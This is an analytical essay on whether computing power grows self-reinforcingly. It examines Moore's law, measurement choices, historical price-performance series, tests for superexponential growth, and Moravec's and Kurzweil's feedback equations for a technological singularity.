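# Self-reinforcing growth in computing power and how far it can be extrapolated

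## Moore's law, chip-making and the claim that computers improve themselves

Engineers use computers to design computers, and each generation of machines is more capable than the one its designers worked on. Some forecasters conclude that growth in computing power is self-reinforcing, with better computers hastening the arrival of still better ones. This idea matters most for forecasts that reach decades ahead. If growth is self-reinforcing, forecasters have some reason to expect it to continue or even accelerate. If it depends instead on money, manufacturing skill and the remaining room for miniaturization, the accuracy of a forecast depends on guessing correctly how long those will last.

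The trend at issue is usually Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles about every two years. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon with many electronic components, mostly transistors, the tiny switches from which engineers build logic and memory. The law is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. It describes a pattern in the chips made so far, and no physical principle guarantees it.

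### What Moore observed

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a more crowded chip is also more likely to contain a fault, and past some point the cost of discarded chips makes each working component more expensive. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, estimated that it had been doubling about every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975 at the same rate. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this trend on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

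Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had kept close to yearly doubling, a 65,000-fold rise since the single planar transistor of 1959. (His measure had changed slightly, from the chips with the lowest cost per component in 1965 to the most complex chips on sale.) Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. The newest memory chips wasted almost none, so he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four and growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. That forecast fits his figures fairly well, since a 640-fold gain over sixteen years, without any contribution from cleverness, is a doubling every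 21 months.

Moore himself changed the law's rate within ten years of first stating it. Mollick (2006) found the law's reputation as a stable measure for the industry odd, given this change.

### Transistors are not speed, price or energy

The number of transistors in a computer, its speed, its cost and its electricity use are separate quantities, but they improved together for several decades, which made it easy to treat them as one. They improved together because transistors followed a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM set out in 1974: as a transistor shrinks, its power use falls in proportion to its area, so engineers can pack transistors more densely and switch them faster without producing more heat per square millimeter. After the rule broke down in the mid-2000s, transistor counts kept rising, but the clock speed of a single processor nearly stopped increasing.

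In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reasoned that computing power quadruples every 24 months, because chips hold twice as many transistors and also run twice as fast, since electrons have less distance to travel. He assumed that speed grows as fast as the number of transistors, which is too generous even under Dennard's rule. Doubling the number of transistors in a given area shortens each distance by a factor of about 1.4, so speed rises 1.4 times and computing power 2.8 times. If the extra transistors come from a larger chip, distances do not shrink at all.

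A chip can have more transistors simply because it is larger. Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* mentions a chip with 4 trillion transistors, which a company unveiled in 2024. Measured from 65,000 in 1975, that is a doubling every 23 months, almost exactly Moore's revised rate. But the chip takes up most of a silicon wafer, while an ordinary processor takes up a small fraction of one. The industry's total output is a separate measure. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled a stretch of the 1970s when the total number of transistors ever made more than doubled each year, which reflects new factories and new customers as much as better chips.

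For long comparisons, Kurzweil preferred price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation, because it also captures improvements in how designers organize a computer.

### Converting between growth rates

Forecasters quote growth as a doubling time, a yearly percentage or a multiple per decade, and much confusion comes from moving carelessly between them. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then

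doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

growth per decade = (1 + g)^10

A quantity that grows 60 percent a year doubles every 1.47 years, or about 18 months, because ln 2 / ln 1.6 = 0.693 / 0.470. Over ten years it grows by a factor of about 110 (1.6^10).

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay written at Stanford University and revised in 1978, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) found that the price of an electronic switch had dropped tenfold every five years, counting gains in speed and reliability. The price therefore fell by 37 percent a year, and the number of switches that a dollar could buy rose by 58 percent a year, again doubling every 18 months and growing a hundredfold per decade.

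| Doubling time | Yearly growth | Growth per decade | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | Moore, components per chip, 1965 |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | Moravec, switches per dollar, 1950 to mid-1970s |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | Moore, components per chip, revised in 1975 |
| 36 months | 26% | 10-fold | Kurzweil, speed per dollar, 1910 to 1950 |

Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound into large ones. Over thirty years, growth of 60 percent a year multiplies a quantity by 1.3 million, about seven times the 190,000 that results from growth of 50 percent. A short run of data could hardly show which of the two rates is correct.

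### How a chip comes about

A small group of engineers first decides on a chip's architecture, which covers what the chip should do, how many processing units and how much memory it should have, and how these connect. They try out the options in software models but choose among them largely by judgment. Other engineers then describe the circuits in a specialized programming language, and a program translates that description into a network of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

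Designers simulate the chip before it is built. The simulation runs far slower than the finished hardware will, so they can test only a small fraction of the situations the chip will meet. More computing power lets them run more tests each night, but people still have to think of the tests and find the cause when one fails. The next stage is layout, in which programs position every gate and route the wires between them. Other programs then check whether signals arrive in time, whether the drawn shapes obey the factory's rules and whether the layout still matches the intended logic. If a check fails, the engineers have to go back one or more steps.

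Design automation software simulates, lays out and checks chips. The design cycle covers all the work from specifying a chip to sending its finished layout to the factory. Computers do more in this part of chip-making than in any other, and nobody could place and wire the components of a modern chip without them.

After that point, machines do most of the work. The factory needs a set of masks, which are plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Computers do the heavy calculations needed to distort the patterns so that they print correctly, and a machine then writes each plate with an electron beam. The factory repeats a few basic operations hundreds of times on a silicon wafer: coating it, exposing it to light through a mask, etching it, depositing new material and measuring the result. This takes weeks or months, and a faster computer does not speed up the chemical steps.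 If the first chips have a design fault, the team corrects the layout, orders new masks and waits again.

All of this requires a factory that can make transistors of the required size. Process development is the laboratory and factory work that makes it possible to manufacture a new generation of smaller or better transistors. It takes years and comes before the chips that will use it. Engineers use computers to simulate the new transistor and analyze measurements, but they learn most from trial wafers. They also often depend on new machines that equipment makers need years to perfect.

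Moore's 1975 breakdown suggests how much this second kind of work matters. Of the sixteen doublings in a 65,000-fold rise, a little over nine came from larger chips and finer lines. Both came from cleaner factories and sharper printing, where design programs played little part. Some of the remaining doublings came from new kinds of device, which also needed factory work. Computer-aided design therefore cannot have been the main cause of the rise, at least in those years.

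### The claim and where it came from

In Kurzweil's version of the self-reinforcement claim, computers help engineers design better computers. Engineers designed the early machines on paper, but they design later ones on workstations that work out much of the detail. Kurzweil treated this as one case of a general law of evolution, in which the products of each stage become the tools for making the next. More powerful computers, he wrote, allow people to design still more powerful ones "and to do so more quickly". He added a separate feedback loop in which people spend more on improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. He expected the two loops together to produce superexponential growth, in which doubling times shorten, and he put the argument into equations.

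The hope for automated design is as old as Moore's law. In 1965 Moore worried about having to spread the engineering cost of a large chip over few copies, and he suggested that "design automation procedures" might one day turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without special engineering. He saw this as a way to save money and drew no conclusion about the pace of progress.

Moravec did describe such a loop, at first only for software. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that artificial intelligence research suffered from a shortage of computing power. With more of it, researchers could test schemes by experiment, let compilers write efficient code and use algebra programs to speed up theory, and these gains "would improve the very systems being used". He kept the passage when he merged his essays the next year into *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977).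 In the revised *Today's Computers* essay, he extended the loop to hardware, predicting that once machines matched people, owners could set them to work as programmers and engineers on the machines' own hardware and software.

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) described the hardware loop as existing practice. He wrote that designers had by then used other computers to help design most new computers and all new integrated circuits. Programs could already turn circuit diagrams into chip patterns, simulate designs and look for errors, and he expected these aids to improve as computers did. He predicted that designers would therefore be able to manage more complex hardware. Kurzweil's claim that they would finish sooner does not follow from this. If chips grow more complicated as fast as the tools improve, better tools may only keep the design cycle from getting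 longer. Moravec had given a reason to expect this in 1976, when he observed that the number of possible arrangements to search rises exponentially with the number of parts, unless designers build in stages from ready-made pieces.

Both authors also make two claims that are better kept apart. The first is that computers are useful tools for human designers, which was plainly true by 1978. The second is that machines will replace the designers, an idea Kurzweil traces to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion". Evidence for the first claim does not yet support the second.

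### What an assessor has to settle

Designers do use computers to develop new hardware, but the importance of this loop depends on its feedback strength, the percentage by which hardware progress speeds up when designers get one percent more computing power. At a strength of 0.1, a tenfold increase in their computing power would speed up progress by only 26 percent; at a strength of 1, it would make progress ten times as fast. We can't infer the strength from a smooth curve of past growth, because other causes would produce much the same curve. Moravec himself described one such cause when he wrote that each drop in price widened the market and so fueled further advances. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who suggested another, that Moore's law might be a set of industry goals that companies work to meet.

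Moore's law shows the risk of extrapolating a trend too far. A forecaster in 1975 who extended the previous sixteen years of yearly doubling for another ten would have expected a 1,024-fold gain. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain, so the forecast would have been 32 times too high. Forecasters have to allow for such structural breaks, which are lasting changes in growth rate that earlier data did not show. Moore anticipated the slowdown by asking what each part of the growth depended on and which part was about to run out.

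The natural way to score a forecast that compares a personal computer with a large government computing facility is to measure the catch-up lag, the years until a personal computer matches a named large machine of an earlier date. Moravec's figures from the 1970s give a rough example. About $1,000 then bought a small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, the standard machine of artificial intelligence laboratories, while the largest scientific computers cost around $10 million and ran about 100 times faster than a PDP-10. At his long-run rate of tenfold every five years, a $1,000 machine would need a little over ten years to catch up. At the hundredfold gain he expected over the next five years, it would need about half that. The score also depends on whether one compares the machines' theoretical maximum speeds or their speeds on a real program, and on whether the forecaster named the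 large machine in advance.

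## Choosing a measure and testing whether growth is speeding up

A forecaster has to decide what to count before claiming that computing power grows faster every decade. The five measures in common use suit different questions.

| Measure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | How complicated a chip can a factory make? | Rises when chips get bigger, even if they get no faster |
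| Cost per transistor | Does miniaturization still make components cheaper? | Ignores how well designers use the components |
| Price-performance | How much computing does a fixed budget buy? | Depends on how one rates speed and adjusts prices |
| Operations per joule | How much computing does a fixed supply of electricity allow? | Depends on how hard the machine is working |
| Speed on a fixed program | How much sooner will a given job finish? | Test programs go out of date |

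Price-performance and speed on a fixed program are the most relevant measures for the claim that computers help to make better computers, because an engineering team cares how many simulations its budget buys and how long each one takes. Forecasters often use transistor counts instead, probably because they are easier to find.

### Two chips and four doubling times

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium 4 of November 2000 had 42 million, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. The transistor count therefore doubled 14.2 times in 29 years, or once every 25 months. Other published specifications for these chips give quite different growth rates. The 4004 ran at up to 740,000 clock cycles per second, needed eight cycles for a simple instruction and worked on 4-bit numbers. The Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 billion cycles per second,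 could complete up to three simple operations per cycle and worked on 32-bit numbers.

| Measure | Gain, 1971 to 2000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 2,000-fold | 32 months |
| Transistors | 18,000-fold | 25 months |
| Peak operations per second | 49,000-fold | 22 months |
| Peak operations per second, times bits per number | 390,000-fold | 19 months |

Only the last row comes close to the 18 months people often quote as Moore's law. Its calculation assumes that the Pentium 4 always works at its theoretical maximum and counts longer numbers as a full gain. That is fair for a program that needs longer numbers, but it greatly overstates the gain for one that adds single digits.

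Number length now distorts the trend in the opposite direction. Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, so AI chips increasingly use numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, and memory can deliver more of them per second, so halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's operations per second, approximately. If speed at 32 bits doubles every 30 months, it doubles four times in ten years. A chart that starts with 32-bit operations and ends with 8-bit ones will show about six doublings over the same period, or one every 20 months. A simulation that needs 32 bits throughout will still get only four.

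Yearly growth rates can be ordinary or logarithmic. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives the rise in transistors as 34 percent a year. This is a logarithmic rate, calculated by dividing the natural logarithm of the total growth factor by the number of years. The equivalent ordinary rate is 40 percent. Mistaking the 34 percent for an ordinary rate gives a doubling time of 28 months instead of 25. The correct doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by the logarithmic rate, expressed as a decimal.

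### Peak ratings, test programs and prices

A chip's peak rating is the speed it would reach if every part were busy all the time. In practice, processors often wait for data. Ilkka Tuomi noted in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that a processor's links to outside memory are usually about ten times slower than the connections within the chip. If processors improve faster than these links, peak speed will grow faster than the speed of most programs.

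Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test programs, avoid this problem but have others. Tuomi describes how computer makers learned to tailor their compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, to one popular benchmark. This was part of the reason the benchmark was revised in 1992. Even without such tailoring, two benchmarks can give different rates of improvement. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared the scores of 30 personal computers on two benchmarks over eleven months. Machines that scored high on one generally scored high on the other, with a correlation of 0.96. But one benchmark showed an improvement of 38 percent a year and the other 24 percent, which means doubling times of 22 and 35 months for the same machines. Nordhaus asked the publishers about the difference and got no explanation.

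Comparisons over periods longer than these short eleven months gave closer results. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 52 percent a year on one of these benchmarks and by 62 percent on Nordhaus's own index. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 16 and 13 months, so total growth over the ten years still differed almost threefold.

Whether costs are adjusted for prices or for wages matters mainly when growth is slow. Nordhaus found that from manual arithmetic to 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of 7 trillion relative to general prices and 73 trillion relative to wages. This tenfold difference comes to only about 1.5 percentage points a year from 1850 to 2006. That hardly matters when computing improves by 50 percent a year, but Nordhaus estimates that it improved by only about 3 percent a year before the Second World War. The choice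 of adjustment can therefore change the early growth rate by half, which affects any claim that growth later sped up.

### What the long series show

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, charted the computing speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), that $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Speed per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling about every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling about every two years. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s.

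The two-year figure differs slightly from his estimate in the 1970s that switches per dollar doubled every 18 months from 1950 on. Both may be right, since switches and computing speed need not grow at the same pace.

Kurzweil drew a similar chart of calculations per second per $1,000 and described the curve as a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. His chart is not fully independent support for Moravec's, because the sources listed for it in *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* include Moravec's data file and one of Moravec's books. The investor Steve Jurvetson later extended Kurzweil's chart. *Moore's law over 125 years* (2023) puts the doubling time at two years over the whole period and one year over the most recent 35 years.

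Nordhaus worked with 253 devices and gave more attention to the early ones. He defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several measures. He used addition speed for the oldest devices, a formula that combines several characteristics for machines from about 1945 to 1975, and benchmarks after that. To check whether errors had built up along the chain, he had a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this test, compared with 410 billion times in the index. That is good agreement for such a long chain, although the test covers only simple arithmetic.

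| Period | Moravec's doubling time | Nordhaus's doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 4 years | about 23 years |
| From the 1940s to 1980 | 2 years | 22 months |
| After 1980 | 18 months, later 12 | 13 months |

The two series agree fairly well from the 1940s on but disagree badly before that. Growth of 3 percent a year produces roughly a threefold gain over forty years, while Moravec's series shows a thousandfold gain. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) estimated that computing improved perhaps tenfold over the whole century before the war.

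Poor data can explain only part of this. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for just 12 of the 32 pre-1940 technologies he examined, and estimates of a machine's performance differed by as much as a factor of three. But an error of that size would only change Moravec's early doubling time from four years to between three and a half and five. A likelier cause is the difference in how Moravec and Nordhaus counted costs. Nordhaus included operating costs as well as the price of the machine, and an adding machine's operating costs per calculation are high because it is slow and needs a clerk.

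The disagreement matters because the two histories suggest different kinds of growth. In Moravec's, the doubling time shortens gradually across the century, whereas in Nordhaus's, progress is slow until about 1944, the most likely break according to his statistical test, and then speeds up abruptly. Growth fell to 22 percent a year in the 1970s, a doubling time of more than three years, before accelerating again in the mid-1980s. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period.

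### Testing for a rising growth rate

On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, steady exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth curves upward. A simple test is to fit

log y = a + bt + ct²

where y is computing power and t is time. If c is clearly above zero, the growth rate is rising. However, machines from neighboring years share the same technology, so they tend to lie above or below the line together. A test that treats each machine as independent evidence will be too confident.

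Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, allowed for this. They studied six series: storage, transmission speed and computing speed, each with and without cost. Five of them reach back to the nineteenth century. The trend they fitted was

log y = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt))

Here α and β set the level and slope, and λ decides the shape. When λ is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. To see what other values mean, one can differentiate it to get the growth rate, β / (1 + λ(α + βt)), and divide ln 2 by the result:

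doubling time = ln 2 × (1 + λ(α + βt)) / β

The doubling time is a linear function of t with a slope of λ ln 2. If λ is −0.05, for example, the doubling time shrinks by about four months per decade. With any negative λ, it eventually reaches zero, and at that date the formula predicts infinite computing power.

Nagy and colleagues found that λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series, so they rejected constant exponential growth. They also pointed out that infinite performance is physically impossible, so growth of this form has to break down at some point. The predicted dates for infinity were also too uncertain to be useful. Moravec's figures show how easily such an extrapolation goes wrong. His average doubling times were four years for 1900 to 1940 and two years for 1940 to 1980. If these are plotted at the middle of each period, a straight line through them reaches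 a doubling time of zero in 2000.

Two exponentials joined at a single break also beat the simple exponential in all six series. They did slightly better than the smooth curve in five of the six, by a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than the smooth curve in four. Nagy and colleagues considered all these differences too small to be conclusive.

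The data therefore show that growth was faster late in the period than early on, but they cannot show whether the growth rate rose continuously or jumped once. This distinction is crucial to the self-reinforcement claim because a feedback loop that has been running all along should shorten the doubling time gradually, while a single jump in the 1940s might only reflect the switch to electronics. Nagy and colleagues objected to the broken line because a forecaster who allows one break has no reason to rule out more, and they quoted Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". That is a fair objection to forecasting with a broken line, but it does not make the smooth curve a better account of the past.

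A stricter test would be to fit each model to the data up to, say, 1980 and check which best predicts the next twenty years. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only how well the curves fit the data used to draw them. Their data also came from a collection published in 2006, too early to show much of the slowdown in chip speeds that began around then.

### How the choice of machines can bend the curve

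A long series usually combines several technologies, and this alone can make growth appear to accelerate. Suppose that mechanical calculators double in speed every four years, and that electronic computers start out slower but double every two. A chart of the best machine available will follow the calculators until the computers overtake them, and then its growth rate will jump from 19 to 41 percent a year, even though neither technology's own growth rate has changed. On a logarithmic chart, growth at a constant rate is a straight line, and a path that always follows the highest of several straight lines can only bend upward.

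Nagy and colleagues' series of computing speeds runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Their test can't distinguish acceleration within a technology from a succession of technologies, each improving faster than the last. Extrapolating a curve produced by such a succession assumes that another, faster-growing technology will arrive in time. The acceleration Nordhaus found in the mid-1980s is harder to attribute to a new technology, because integrated circuits were already standard by then. But personal computers were replacing larger machines in those years, so the kind of computer in the sample was changing too.

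Choosing only record-breaking machines can make growth look faster than it was if the data include more machines from later years. Nagy and colleagues had good reason to use records, because historical data have many gaps and the record at each date is easier to define than the average. But the more machines a researcher finds, the further the best of them will tend to be above the trend. Suppose that machines scatter around the trend by a factor of three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The best of two will on average be nearly twice as good as a typical machine, and the best of twenty nearly eight times as good. If a collection has two machines a year at the start and twenty a year two decades later, the records will gain about two doublings that don't reflect progress. A true doubling time of 24 months would then look like 20 months.

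Averages have the opposite weakness, because they rise when poor machines disappear from the market, even if the best ones improve no faster than before. Moravec noticed that the machines on his chart were closer together in the 1990s and suggested that competition had driven out the worst ones.

An assessor can guard against these effects by repeating the test within a single technology, with about the same number of machines in each period, and with both the records and the median. If the acceleration still appears under all these conditions, it is probably real.

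### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi also argued that none of the popular versions of Moore's law had ever been true. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled roughly every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the mid-1980s and every 54 months for the Pentium to Pentium II generations. The counts then jumped because Intel began putting fast memory on the same chip. In 1998, for example, Intel released a 300-megahertz Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, within months, a version with the same clock speed and 19 million transistors. The added transistors were memory. The MIPS ratings of Intel's processors rose only about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s, a doubling time of just over three years.

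He also questioned Moore's claim that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year until 1975. The memory chip that Moore used as his last data point held 16,384 bits, yet Moore calculated as if it had about 64,000 components. This matters less than it seems, because starting from a single transistor in 1959, even 16,384 components would mean a doubling every 14 months.

Tuomi uses price data to argue against claims like Kurzweil's. Economists often estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as memory or processor speed, and use this to work out how the price of a machine of constant quality has changed. Tuomi converted the yearly price falls estimated by Ernst Berndt and colleagues, and separately by Ariel Pakes, into halving times and concluded that the price of computing had not halved every 18 months in any period.

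Tuomi made a mistake when he converted a 30 percent annual price decline into a halving time of 32 months. A price that falls 30 percent a year drops to 0.7 of its previous level, so it halves in ln 2 / −ln 0.7 = 1.94 years, or 23 months. Tuomi's figure is the doubling time for a quantity that grows 30 percent a year. Kurzweil criticized this kind of halving-time arithmetic in his 2003 reply to Tuomi.

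| Estimate | Yearly price fall | Tuomi's halving time | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

With the arithmetic corrected, Berndt and colleagues' estimates imply that prices in the late 1990s halved in less than 18 months, and that the halving time had been getting shorter for two decades, much as Kurzweil claimed. However, Pakes's estimate of the halving time for nearly the same years is almost three times as long, and the correction does not narrow that gap. So although economists did not know how fast the price of computing was falling, as Tuomi said, he was wrong to conclude that the evidence ruled out a halving time of 18 months.

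The two men were also measuring different things. A personal computer's price includes its screen, keyboard and disk drive, while Kurzweil counted only calculations. Tuomi cared more about what people get out of computers, and pointed out that newer software often uses up the extra speed. Economic statistics give this concern some support. *Progress of computing* (2023), a Cambridge working paper, cites a finding that output per worker in Britain's information and communication sector grew less than half as fast in 2008–2019 as in 1998–2007. But a forecast of computing speed can be right even if the extra speed turns out to be less valuable than expected.

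### Energy efficiency after 2000

Energy efficiency has one of the steadiest records of any measure. In 2010, Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, and his colleagues reported that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century. A single exponential fitted the data very closely.

In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time after 2000 had lengthened to about 2.6 years, which cuts the gain per decade from about 80-fold to 14-fold. The slowdown coincided with the end of Dennard scaling and is a clear structural break toward slower growth. Anyone who believes in general acceleration has to explain why growth in such an important measure slowed.

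Some products have improved much faster than the average. The chipmaker AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. That figure is for typical use, in which a laptop is idle much of the time, so it includes savings from switching off unused parts of the chip. A data center that runs its processors constantly at full load saves much less this way.

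### Price-performance in 2025 and the memory shortage

Nvidia's fastest graphics cards for personal computers show how much current price-performance depends on the measure. The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022 at a list price of $1,599, and the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999. According to the company's specifications, peak 32-bit speed rose from 82.6 to 104.8 trillion operations per second. After adjusting for inflation, speed per dollar rose only about 8 percent in 27 months. At that pace, doubling would take about 20 years. The newer card also draws more power, so operations per joule did not improve.

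For AI, Nvidia advertises a rise from 1,321 to 3,352 trillion operations per second, which would double speed per dollar in two years, but most of that gain comes from measuring the older card with 8-bit numbers and the newer one with 4-bit numbers. Programs limited by memory speed see a gain between the 32-bit and AI figures, since the newer card moves data almost 1.8 times as fast. Two expensive cards from one company are too few to establish a trend, but they show that buyers who need 32-bit arithmetic can see very little progress while AI developers see a lot.

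The same card can be used to roughly check the claim of yearly doubling. Moravec rated a 1997 personal computer at about 100 MIPS. Twenty-eight yearly doublings would bring that to 27,000 trillion operations per second by 2025. The RTX 5090 reaches about 1/260 of that speed at 32 bits and 1/8 at 4 bits. The 32-bit figure implies a doubling time of about 17 months, and that rate applies only to work that can be split into thousands of parallel pieces. For other programs, a better guide is a 16-core desktop processor that runs 5 billion cycles per second and four instructions per cycle. Its peak speed is about 3,200 times the 1997 figure, which implies a doubling every 29 months.

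List prices are also becoming less reliable. Since late 2025, a shortage of memory chips has pushed up the price of personal computers, as manufacturers shift production to memory for AI data centers. If memory accounts for a tenth of a computer's price, for instance, and then triples in cost, the computer becomes 20 percent more expensive and its speed per dollar falls by a sixth, even though it runs as fast as before.

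Memory prices have always been erratic. Tuomi cites figures showing that they fell by 41 percent a year in the late 1970s but by only 19 percent a year between 1986 and 1996. A temporary rise distorts the trend less when the series is longer. If the true doubling time were 24 months, a 20 percent price increase in the final year would raise the apparent doubling time to 33 months in a two-year comparison, but only to 25 months in a ten-year one.

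## Writing the feedback as equations

The historical record is not enough to determine whether growth in computing power sped up smoothly or in jumps, and it is even less useful for identifying the cause. Several authors have therefore started by assuming a rule for how computers contribute to progress, then written it as an equation and worked out what growth curve would follow.

In these equations, dW/dt is the rate at which a quantity W increases over time, exp(W) means e^W (e is about 2.718), and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit of time is usually the period in which steady growth multiplies a quantity by e. If computing power doubles every 18 months, one unit is 18 / 0.693, or about 26 months.

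### Moravec's first equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V. He assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

Suppose first that a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, without help from computers. Then dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t), which is an ordinary Moore's law.

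Now suppose that computers alone produce knowledge, in proportion to their speed. Then

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

exp(−W) dW = dt

−exp(−W) = t

Since exp(−W) is 1/V, the last line gives V = −1/t. Time is negative here and increases towards zero. Speed doubles between t = −1 and t = −1/2, and again by t = −1/4. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, and speed becomes infinite at t = 0. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

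Moravec considered a mixture of the two most realistic. People keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V, which has the solution

V = 1 / (exp(−t) − 1)

Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1. If the human-only doubling time is 18 months, that happens exactly 18 months before the singularity. Eleven years before the singularity, computers are less than 1 percent faster than under ordinary Moore's law, and four years before it they are about 19 percent faster. Nobody could detect the first difference in price and speed data, and the second would be easy to miss.

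### Kurzweil's model and its spending assumption

Kurzweil used the same two quantities but linked them more cautiously. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he made speed per dollar proportional to knowledge, and the growth of knowledge proportional to speed:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth, so the doubling time stays constant even though computers help to produce the knowledge that improves them.

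To get acceleration, Kurzweil added the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t))

This is his double exponential, in which W₀ is now only a scaling constant. Dividing the second line by W gives a growth rate of c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t), which rises exactly as fast as spending, so all of the acceleration comes from the assumption about spending.

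Kurzweil also fitted a double exponential to twentieth-century machines. With S as calculations per second per $1,000, his formula is

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

The doubling time in this formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, so the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the century. If Kurzweil's model were right, spending on computing would also have risen only 3.4-fold, or 1.2 percent a year. But he put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, which would imply roughly $300 billion a year in 1900, far more than was actually spent. Extra spending must therefore have produced a much less than proportional increase in progress.

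Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, saw no clear reason why resources should grow on a fixed schedule, since better technology presumably enlarges the economy that provides them. If N is proportional to W, for example, then dW/dt is proportional to W², and the model has a singularity. Kurzweil's argument that cheaper computing attracts more spending implies such a link, but his equations omit it, which is why their solutions stay finite.

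In their work on AI and economic growth, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones call the two outcomes Type I and Type II growth explosions. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, as in Kurzweil's model. In a Type II explosion, the quantity itself becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Moravec's.

### The dispute over how speed depends on knowledge

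Kurzweil and Moravec discussed the equations with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay introduced the term "technological singularity". Vinge had argued that minds more intelligent than ours would create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, but offered no equations. Sandberg notes that such an argument can lead to either type of explosion, depending on the exact form of the relationship. Much of the disagreement was about that form, particularly how much speed a given amount of knowledge yields.

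Moravec argued for V = exp(W) because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A better sorting method may halve the computation a task needs, a simpler processor design may double the computation from the same number of gates, and a new circuit technology may double the number of gates in the same space. Together these would make the task eight times as fast. Kurzweil agreed that innovations multiply and called his own assumption, V = c₁W, conservative.

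Yet Moravec thought his own assumption "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through a growing stock of it may take more and more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between W and V. Replacing exp(W) with exp(√W) still produced a singularity, which disappeared only when he reduced the link to V = W. There is also a singularity with V = W², which describes the case where knowledge increases both the speed of each computer and the number of computers. Moravec had expected growth in this range to be tame. But with steady human work added, the equation is dW/dt = 1 + W², and its solution, W = tan(t), becomes infinite at t = π/2.

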